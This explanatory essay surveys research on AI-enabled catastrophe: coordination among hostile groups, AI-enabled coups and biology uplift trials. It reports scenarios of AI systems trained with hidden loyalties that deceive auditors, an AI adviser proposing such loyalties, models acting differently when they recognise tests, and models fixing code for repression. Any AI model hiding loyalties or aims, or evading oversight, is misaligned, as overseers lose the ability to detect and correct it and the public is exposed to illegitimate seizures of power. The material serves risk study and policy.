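Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved. Such trades work best when one arrangement can largely satisfy both sides. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

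People with similar values can have less room to bargain than people with different ones. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care most about worship but follow different gods. Each has more to gain from trading with an environmentalist than with the other, because no act of worship serves both gods. Would-be rulers have the same problem, since each wants a position that only one of them can hold. People who want to destroy the same society don't have this conflict, because a single act of destruction would fully satisfy them all.

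A public good benefits many people at once, whoever pays for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* applies the idea to outcomes that people with otherwise different values all care about. Someone who moves a dollar from a private purpose to a shared one gives up a little, and may gain a great deal if many others do the same. Forethought suggests that the content of people's shared goals may matter more than the priority they give them. The mechanism that could fund cures for disease would also fund destruction if enough groups wanted it.

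Adding more groups creates other problems. Ten groups that each value the project at 15 value it at 150 in total, more than A and B do together. But they form 45 pairs, each a possible source of quarrels or leaks. Any three groups could also refuse to pay, and the other seven would still value the project at 105 before coordination costs, so every group has a reason to let the others pay. A and B have no such reason, because the project fails if either drops out.

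Threats, however, can make destruction profitable for people who do not want it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether Bob agrees or refuses, he probably thinks the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

Suppose A and B no longer value the project at all, but the victims would still lose 200. Building the means of attack costs 100 and coordination costs 10, so any ransom above 110 gives A and B a profit. They don't need to share a destructive aim. B may join even though an attack would harm B too, because it expects the victims to pay.

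For the same reason, the victims may not believe that B would carry out the threat. A device or contract that bound A and B to attack if nobody paid would make the threat more credible. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary of research on risks from many interacting AI systems, mentions malicious commitments of this general kind. The victims could in turn commit never to pay, which would remove the profit if A and B believed them.

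Forethought worries that even rare threats could do enormous damage if people carried some of them out. On many moral views, suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, and it may also take fewer resources to produce. Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone, but says it has not studied the subject closely. Little has been published about it, partly because researchers fear that discussing threats makes them more likely. The case that opposed groups could use AI for extortion therefore rests mostly on reasoning, with very little evidence about how often anyone would try it.

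### What armed groups have done so far

The evidence on cooperation between militant groups is better, though it concerns much smaller projects. Kempkey and colleagues draw on a 2015 typology by the terrorism researcher Assaf Moghadam, which ranges from transactional cooperation, the loosest kind, to full mergers.

States have also made limited deals with armed groups. The Irish Republican Army obtained weapons from Libya. More recently, according to reports that Kempkey and colleagues cite, Ukraine sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group fighting a Syrian government that Russia supported. Ukraine and the group had little in common besides an opponent. According to the same reports, the help played only a modest role, since the group had been making drones since 2019. In both cases one side supplied the other with conventional weapons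 or skills, whereas a joint plan for mass killing would have required much more trust.

Kempkey and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of terrorist networks in Indonesia, in which Mirra Noor Milla and colleagues used documents and interviews with detainees to map who was connected to whom. Operational leaders were more central than ideological ones, and the strongest ties were personal relationships. This partly supports the coordination argument, because it suggests that doctrinal differences may not be the main obstacle to groups combining. But it also suggests that personal trust is the most important bond, and there is little reason to think that software can create that trust between strangers.

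Kempkey and colleagues use Iran as an example of how long it takes a state to build a network of allied forces. Over four decades, Iran trained, armed and funded such forces across the Middle East, mainly through the Quds Force, a branch of its military. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could let other states build similar networks faster by automating routine communication and logistics. But a state would still have to provide the weapons and money, and would probably still need patience. Iran's experience is also better evidence about a government and its allies than about small groups that are hostile to each other.

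They use these precedents to judge whether AI-enabled coordination would raise each term in their formula for expected harm. Their ratings follow a scale that British intelligence analysts use to put probabilities into words.

| Term | Near term | Future | Main obstacle in the near term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Unlikely to rise | Realistic possibility | Distrust, ideology and competition remain |
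| Success rate | Unlikely to rise | Realistic possibility | AI cannot replace long relationships |
| Severity | Unlikely to rise | Realistic possibility | Limited exchanges do not integrate the groups closely enough |

Kempkey and colleagues have low confidence in these judgements, less than in their ratings for AI-assisted planning or for skills that spread from conflict zones. They know of no case in which AI let groups coordinate with each other in a way they could not before. The ratings also concern only whether a term would rise, so a "realistic possibility" could refer to a very small increase. All the ratings assume that the groups get hold of sufficiently capable AI.

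Some of the expected gains in coordination may not come from AI. Kempkey and colleagues argue that secure communications can reduce the risk of exposure, but they cite a 2016 article on how terrorists use encryption. Militants were using encryption well before today's AI agents existed.

### Infiltration, distrust and rivalry

Easier search for partners could make infiltration worse. Suppose that one in ten potential partners is an informer. A group that approaches five of them has a 59 per cent chance of avoiding informers. If AI helps it to approach 50, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. A screening method that caught nine in ten informers before the group revealed itself would bring the chance back to about 60 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why wider search is dangerous to a plotter unless screening improves too.

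Approaching one wrong person was enough to expose Moutaux, the French extremist who tried to buy weapons in Ukraine. AI might have helped him find more sellers, but it could equally help the police pose as sellers by giving each invented identity a convincing history. A reader of Krier's essay made a related point about the labour market, where applicants can now produce tailored CVs with almost no effort and employers find it harder to tell who is serious. Some transaction costs are useful because only serious people will accept them. If a militant group trusts people because they have spent years in the movement or taken serious risks for it, a well-written message from an AI agent won't earn the same trust.

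The groups' distrust also extends to what happens after the attack. Krier discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's "political Coase theorem" problem, in which a ruler cannot credibly promise not to abuse his power later because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Armed groups outside the law have the same problem with each other. If A would come out of a joint attack stronger, B has to consider that A may turn on it next, and this fear counts as part of the harm to B in the worked example. For governments, Krier proposes putting bargains on the public record and automating audits, which both make cheating riskier, but secret groups can't publish their agreements.

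Rivalry matters less to groups that do not expect to survive the catastrophe. A cult that wants to end the world has no spoils to divide and no reason to fear a stronger ally afterwards. But it would have to find a second group that wanted the same thing at the same time, and very few such groups have ever existed.

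## The case that a single dominant actor is the greater danger

A head of state or the chief executive of an AI developer already has staff, money and authority, and does not need to find an ally who shares a destructive aim. Many more people also want power than want mass death. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025). They define an AI-enabled coup as a seizure of political power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

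They mean AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when they wrote, but they thought it likely enough to prepare for.

### What a coup needs today

In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain military coups. Soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. Or they gather the senior generals, declare that everyone in the room supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

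A very small force can carry out a coup. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Coup plots rarely get started in established democracies, because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

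An elected leader can instead weaken the courts and the legislature step by step until nothing restrains him. Political scientists call this an executive coup, and Davidson's main example is Venezuela. The leader still needs officials to carry out his policies and a justification his supporters can accept.

### Three checks that AI could remove

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can delay, resign or leak. An AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leader would do none of this. *AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but don't settle which takes priority, so the robots sometimes follow illegal orders. Even a leader with no plans for a coup could want such machines, because obedient subordinates are useful every day. A better rule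 is also hard to write, because someone has to decide whose interpretation the robots should follow when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the institution using it while working for someone else. This would defeat a different check, the scrutiny of colleagues, buyers and inspectors. A chief executive who had replaced his staff with obedient AI could have it build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. In early 2025, deception that developers had deliberately trained into a model was basic and easy to discover, and training it in took so much technical work that other staff would probably have noticed. Davidson and his co-authors expect secret tampering to become easier as AI takes over AI research, though detection methods should improve too.

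The remaining check is that other people have similar abilities. If everyone had equally good AI, a plotter's opponents could use theirs to expose and counter him. A few people might escape this check by gaining exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Executives could demand unmonitored use of a model, saying that monitoring slows them down, and heads of state could cite national security. Exclusive access might also let someone build a private army, which at present takes many workers and a long time, and the state notices.

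### From a research project to the White House

One scenario in *AI-enabled coups* combines all three factors. In 2030 the US government brings frontier AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, which leaves no rival developers whose AI might have kept the project's in check. It gives the programme's head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has a system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers, who might have objected or warned someone, with AI that obeys only him.

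Reeves comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and his AI workforce builds them that way. Outside testers don't detect the loyalty because their own AI is much weaker. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves. When the President tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state, and the generals cannot override the machines.

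Reeves starts with an understandable fear rather than a plan to become dictator, which makes his motive more believable than that of a cult leader who wants to end the world. But he can succeed only if the government puts one man in charge of a single project, every audit fails, and the armed forces rely heavily on machines from one source. *AI-enabled coups* calls the overall risk "alarmingly high". Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, so that judgement rests on reasoning about future AI.

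### How a lead could become decisive

The outside testers in the scenario fail because Reeves's project is so far ahead. Whether a small lead can grow that large depends on how fast AI improves. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that the ratio between developers' AI capabilities stays fixed if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, but moves in the leader's favour if growth is faster than exponential.

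Suppose that a leader starts at 1.2 on some scale of AI capability and a rival starts at 1. If both double every year, each one's capability after t years is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^t

where x₀ is the starting level. The leader stays 20 per cent ahead however long this continues. Now suppose that better AI also speeds up AI research, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to the level already reached. A formula with this property is

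x(t) = x₀ / (1 − 0.5 × x₀ × t)

| Years | Exponential: leader and rival | Ratio | Faster than exponential: leader and rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 and 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 and 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.4 and 2 | 1.2 | 3 and 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 and 2.8 | 1.2 | 12 and 4 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 3.6 and 3.0 | 1.2 | 30 and 5 | 6 |

The second formula gives the leader infinite capability soon after the last row, so real growth would have to slow down before then. In the faster case, the rival reaches every level four months after the leader. That delay gives the leader a 20 per cent advantage in capability at the start and a sixfold advantage at the end. If both then stop at the same maximum level, the rival catches up four months after the leader gets there.

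A temporary lead therefore becomes a decisive advantage only if the leader uses it to do something the rival cannot undo. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that the leader might buy up more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their projects. The leader could also seize a government. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplied computing power by 100. Whoever made the discovery first could use the extra power to find the next improvements before anyone else.

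A slower route would be to outgrow everyone economically. A country or company that kept a monopoly on the best AI, and grew faster than the rest of the world for long enough, would end up with almost all the world's resources. According to 80,000 Hours, the leader would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, stop its technology from spreading, and not worry about setting a precedent that factions within it could later follow against one another. No country now produces more than a quarter of world output, so this route looks much harder than taking over a state that is already powerful.

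### Amodei's order of concern

Amodei fears that AI will give violent loners a specialist's skills, but he is probably "substantially more" worried about AI being used to seize or wield power. He expects the threat of destruction to come from numerous small actors, because someone with little power can cause destruction wherever attack is much easier than defence. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so he expects that threat to come from the strongest actors and those closest to AI.

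Amodei considers the seizure of power the bigger worry largely because of what AI could do for repression. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and most people will refuse if the orders are extreme enough. AI would remove that limit. It could fly vast swarms of armed drones, pick out dissenters from billions of conversations, and shape the opinions of people who had used it for years. He fears a worldwide dictatorship if one country also gained a large lead over all the others. Davidson, too, told AXRP that he ranks AI-enabled coups above AI-assisted biological attacks, though he had not studied the comparison in depth.

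Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next. Their laws and norms normally stop the army and intelligence services from turning on citizens, but AI tools that need very few operators could bypass those safeguards. He is less worried about autocracies that host large data centres without developing frontier models, though they could seize the data centres. AI companies come last. They have the expertise and reach huge numbers of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

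Amodei concedes that it is awkward for him to rank companies like his own. He has a commercial interest at both ends of the list, since Anthropic is an AI company and competes with Chinese developers. *AI-enabled coups* gives company leaders a more prominent place than he does. The two differ partly because Amodei includes repression by governments that already hold power and need no coup.

### Why the result might last

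Tyrannies have ended through revolt, the tyrant's death or defeat by foreign powers. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could block all three routes. If machines did the work and the fighting, strikes would not hurt the regime and rebels could not match its force. AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after he died. If AI helped a ruler take control of the whole world, there would be no foreign power left to defeat him.

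Each of these claims depends on a strong condition: almost complete automation, AI that keeps the same aims for generations, or worldwide control. A regime that met only some of these conditions could still fall. But Amodei points out that lasting repression may not require a single winner. The world might split into blocs that cannot conquer one another but can each hold down their own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

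80,000 Hours also considers less bleak outcomes. A ruler who was certain of keeping power would have less reason to torture dissidents, and AI might produce so much wealth that even people without a political voice would live well. 80,000 Hours does not find these arguments very convincing, because a secure ruler could also break his promises without consequences.

### Rivals, courts and soldiers

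Amodei argues that the threat of nuclear retaliation might not prevent world conquest by an actor with advanced AI. He suggests the AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. If the takeover relied on surveillance and propaganda, there might also never be a moment when a nuclear response made sense. He accepts that AI may be unable to do these things, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on that.

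Rivals could also counter drones with drones and hacking with better security. Amodei replies that such defences would work only if the defenders had comparable AI, so the outcome would depend on the size of the lead. In the faster-than-exponential example, a rival four months behind could defend itself fairly well in the first year but hardly at all in the last few weeks.

Company leaders trying to seize power within a country would have to overcome the state. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its public release because somebody had found a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports. A government can evidently act fast against a publicly released model, but it would find it harder to act against one whose abilities a company had kept secret. 80,000 Hours warns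 that stronger oversight could make a takeover by a company harder but one by government officials easier.

Davidson told AXRP that a company coup faces technical hurdles that might be insurmountable. Someone with a new test might discover a hidden loyalty years later in a stored copy of a model. Armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and the plotters would have to control all of them. Military reviewers already looking for Chinese spies might notice the tampering.

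A president could avoid most of these problems by acting openly. He could say that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, just as drones already follow orders without checking whether they are legal. Davidson thinks this would violate the intent of the US Constitution but is not confident that its wording forbids it. Legal resistance may therefore be weakest against the person who already has the most lawful authority.

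Davidson thinks a president could seize power during a constitutional crisis even if only 10 per cent of the army's machines obeyed the president, as long as the other 90 per cent did nothing. This applies Singh's account of human coups to machines, and it suggests that a robot army that stays neutral when the law is unclear may offer little protection. In a partly automated army, human soldiers could still resist, but each would need to believe that others would join him.

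### Trusting the machine

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, offered another reason for hope. An AI system that could hide its loyalty to a chief executive might also be able to hide its own aims, and a plotter who gave it control of an army could lose everything to it. People who run AI companies seem to have comfortable lives, so even a 5 per cent chance of this might deter them from trying.

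Davidson was not convinced. He argued that a company could train its system to fool outside auditors while holding back harder tests that the system had never learned to pass. If the system passed those too, the company would have some reason to trust it. He also expected companies to deploy AI widely despite doubts about its aims, so adding a hidden loyalty might not seem much riskier to them. But he conceded that a plotter would probably have to push AI into the armed forces faster than rival companies did, and that a company worried about its own systems would hesitate to do so.

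A plotter's private tests may be less reliable than Davidson suggests. Researchers at Anthropic, describing how they search AI models for misbehaviour, warn that a model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Still, fear of the AI won't deter a president who wrongly believes that his robots are loyal. He may carry out a successful coup before the machines replace him.

### Machines that refuse

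Developers could also train AI to refuse illegitimate orders, as a conscientious officer would. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. When asked directly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted every request. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, xAI's Grok 4 about half, and DeepSeek V3.2 just over a fifth.

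But when Hall asked for routine changes to software whose code was plainly meant for repression, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a "social credit" database without questioning its purpose. AI models did the scoring, and he had not yet checked a sample of it against human judgement. If the finding holds up, these models share a weakness with human helpers who see only a harmless-looking part of a plot, even though the models could see evidence of the purpose in the code.

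Hall notes that his test cannot show what someone with special access could make a model do. According to *AI-enabled coups*, developers' employees already use versions with few safeguards, and further training can make a model ignore its original rules. A model's refusals would therefore do little to stop a company's leaders unless somebody else controlled who could retrain it.

A model's refusals can also help an illegitimate ruler. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) finds that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people get round rules, even when the rules are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. After a coup, such a model might refuse to help people evade the new ruler's decrees while still doing paperwork for the officials who enforce them.

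*AI-enabled coups* recommends training AI to follow the law, but acknowledges that the law will sometimes be unclear. If AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions in those cases, that person would gain far too much power. If it deferred to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If it interpreted the text for itself, somebody might exploit a loophole. Davidson and his co-authors have no complete solution, but suggest testing the rules in advance against as many unusual cases as people and AI can think of.

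### Spreading control

Because refusals may fail, *AI-enabled coups* also recommends preserving some of the checks that human staff provide today. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, so different officers could control different groups of machines, or large operations could require several people's approval. Armed forces should also use AI from several independent developers and fit autonomous weapons with an off-switch that does not rely on the AI's own judgement.

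Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI developers put separate teams in charge of separate stages of training and let independent auditors inspect a model's code and training data for hidden loyalties. Security rules should bind even the most senior executives. When a developer's strongest capabilities are too dangerous to release to everyone, it should share them with several groups, such as auditors and legislators from different political parties. They also recommend avoiding a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

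One of Amodei's remedies could make a coup more dangerous. He would deny China advanced chips so that a coalition of democracies could gain predominance in AI and contain autocracies. He also wants firm limits at home, including a complete ban on using AI for mass surveillance of citizens or mass propaganda, and he is wary of letting a handful of people operate a drone army. But if the coalition were strong enough to contain every autocracy, anyone who seized control of its leading member would gain much more power.

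A powerful leader might simply remove the safeguards before seizing power. *AI-enabled coups* accepts this danger but argues that safeguards would still help, partly because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own and other powerful people would resist changes that reduce their influence. However, a dispute in early 2026 suggests that contracts may be a fragile defence. Hall recounts that Amodei drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Defense Department, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. A government that sees a supplier's conditions this way can look for a more compliant one.

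Davidson and his co-authors also argue that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. This reply seems stronger. In their scenario, Reeves turns to hidden loyalties only after his private adviser suggests them, when he already has a workforce that will carry out the idea without question. If several people had needed to approve each change to the models, he would have had to explain himself to them before he had an army.

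## Whether practical barriers still stop small groups from mass attacks

A hostile small group starts without the staff, money or government trust that Dr Reeves has in the coup scenario. It also has to cross the execution gap between knowing how an attack works and being able to carry it out. Aum Shinrikyo never managed this with biological weapons, despite having scientists and roughly $1 billion in assets.

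AI might narrow the gap by raising a person's chance of completing a harmful task, an effect called uplift. Most published measurements of uplift concern biology, because a contagious germ is one of the few weapons with which a handful of people might kill millions. The results vary widely depending on whether researchers asked people to answer questions, write plans or do laboratory work.

### Why sceptics expect little change

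Sceptics argue that a lack of information was seldom the only thing stopping an attacker. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

These figures suggest that very few biologists want to commit mass murder, which Amodei also believes, but they don't show what a would-be murderer could do with a biologist's knowledge. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to tell whether lack of knowledge is the real barrier.

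The sceptics have a better argument in the need for hands-on skill. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale points out that producing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Experiments often fail, and the experimenter has to work out why. Scientists call this know-how tacit knowledge, because people acquire it through practice and find it hard to write down.

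GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* focuses on the risk that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus to cause an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that currently make this very unlikely, including the difficulty of finding a virus with epidemic potential.

A more general objection comes from the Breakthrough Journal, whose contributors have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe. They claim no special knowledge of AI and accept that criminals and other non-state actors could do terrible damage with it. But they think new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and anyone who predicts a catastrophe should examine each step that would lead to it.

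Suppose an attack has five stages (all figures here are invented). Two depend mainly on knowledge, while the other three require materials or practical skill. A novice has a 30 per cent chance of completing each stage, independent of the others.

| What AI improves | Chance of completing all five stages |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.24% |
| The two knowledge stages, to 90% each | 2.2% |
| All five stages, to 60% each | 7.8% |

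Even perfect knowledge would raise the chance of success to only 2.7 per cent, so the sceptics are right that practical stages can keep the chance of success low. But in the second row the attack is still nine times as likely to succeed as it was without AI, which would matter if many people tried. The sceptics' case depends on how high the practical barriers are and whether AI can lower those too.

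### Plans and test scores

Early results supported the sceptics. In January 2024 the American think tank RAND published an experiment in which 12 teams each spent 80 hours planning a biological attack, some with AI and some with only the internet. According to EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, the plans of the two groups did not differ significantly in viability. The models RAND tested are now several generations old.

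Later planning trials gave different results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published experiments on human participants. In 2024 Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts. A 2025 trial of its newer models found uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. But Anthropic also reported a controlled laboratory test in 2025, with only eight participants, that found no evidence of uplift. Amodei's statement that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success may therefore describe planning better than laboratory work.

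In December 2025, two RAND scientists demonstrated that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of assembling a virus's genetic material, Hindustan Times reports. This doesn't contradict RAND's earlier result, because both the methods and the models were different. The 2024 experiment compared people with and without AI, which is the right way to measure uplift, but it judged only their plans. The 2025 demonstration dealt with a real technical obstacle, but it can't show how much more likely a novice is to overcome that obstacle with AI.

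The largest measured gains come from problems that people solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, worked under one condition throughout. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87).

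The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

AI models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, leading experts averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI scored 28 per cent. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own, Hindustan Times reports. Many novices would evidently have scored higher by copying the model's answers, but in a laboratory a person still has to turn the advice into physical work.

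### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest randomised trial of this question so far. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks they worked four hours a day, five days a week, on tasks that resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

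The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

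Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
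| Median forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Rate assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Nine completions are too few to show whether AI helped, hindered or made no difference. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

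But the trial is evidence against a very large effect. If the true success rate with AI had been the 40.4 per cent that the researchers assumed, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished instead of four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also says the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect".

In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial. The other two were a basic measuring exercise and a test of the finished product. The analysis suggests that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect, although the estimated probability that AI helped is about 85 per cent under the statistical model.

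The same model estimates that AI makes people about 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task would wrongly suggest that AI nearly triples the chance, because AI did not help equally with every task. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, but fewer of them finished the DNA assembly.

The AI group also got further before failing, and had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. That progress might matter for a plotter who could keep trying for a year, though the trial cannot show how many participants would eventually have succeeded.

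In other ways, a real attacker would have a much harder time. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. Participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, and they had no reason to hide their work. The 5 to 7 per cent who finished had completed part of the work under conditions that few hostile groups could arrange.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

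The effect may have been small because AI could not supply tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn from video than from text. Over the weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the group without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offer a different explanation. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, they read the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing components, a step that can be done entirely at a computer.

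By the new count, only 29 people in the AI group went into the laboratory with an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) completed the task. In the original analysis, 56 people appeared to have chosen correctly, so the same 12 successes came to only 21 per cent, which seemed to show that most had failed in the laboratory work. The count fell because many people had requested several components and then used the wrong ones.

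If this is right, better advice alone could have produced more successes. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41 per cent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right components may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The task was also only one of the three in the core sequence.

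Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This makes the trial a poor guide to current models and weakens the sceptics' case, since some of what looked like a lasting lack of manual skill may have been caused by flaws in the older models.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, goes further and argues that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard, and five of them completed the whole core sequence without a teacher. But they all had a laboratory, so the need for equipment and materials may remain a strong barrier even if inexperience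 is a weaker one than sceptics suppose.

Newer models still struggle with some decisions that experienced scientists make. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which reflected what the original laboratory had decided. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. The test comes from a company, Gamow Labs. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the exact scores are uncertain.

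Engineers are also trying to build AI that helps people with laboratory work. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system that watches users' hands through a small camera and warns them before they pick up the wrong tube. A tool like this could teach some of what participants in the trial looked for on YouTube. Nobody has yet shown how much it would improve a novice's chances on a task as long as Active Site's.

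### People who already have some training

AI may help a person with some biological training more than it helps a complete novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that people with basic university-level training can ask more precise questions and better judge the answers. Most of the experts who spoke to Transformer also worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. When Google and Anthropic asked experts to test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts' research but tended to confuse novices by flattering them or leaving out detail.

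If AI mainly helps people who are partly trained, the number of people able to attack will rise more slowly than Amodei fears. His argument about violent loners would still hold in a weaker form, because partly trained people far outnumber the few specialists who could attack without AI's help.

Active Site's trial directly tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work, as one of its researchers notes in a piece for METR (2026). To study expert teams, researchers would have to recruit scarce specialists and define success for something nobody has done. He also thinks trials like his may underestimate AI, because participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, four in ten people in the AI group never gave the models a photograph of their work.

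### What developers say, and who has checked

Developers publish their own judgements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In December 2025 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2 was close to being able to help novices cause serious harm with biology, according to Transformer. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under level 3 of its scale of safeguards. It said the model did not merit level 4, but it had not yet officially defined that level, so outsiders could not check the claim against a fixed standard. Anthropic also admitted that it was unsure how uplift in tests translates into real-world uplift.

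OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. These decisions were mainly precautions and don't show that the models are providing such help. Test results are also becoming harder to interpret because models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use.

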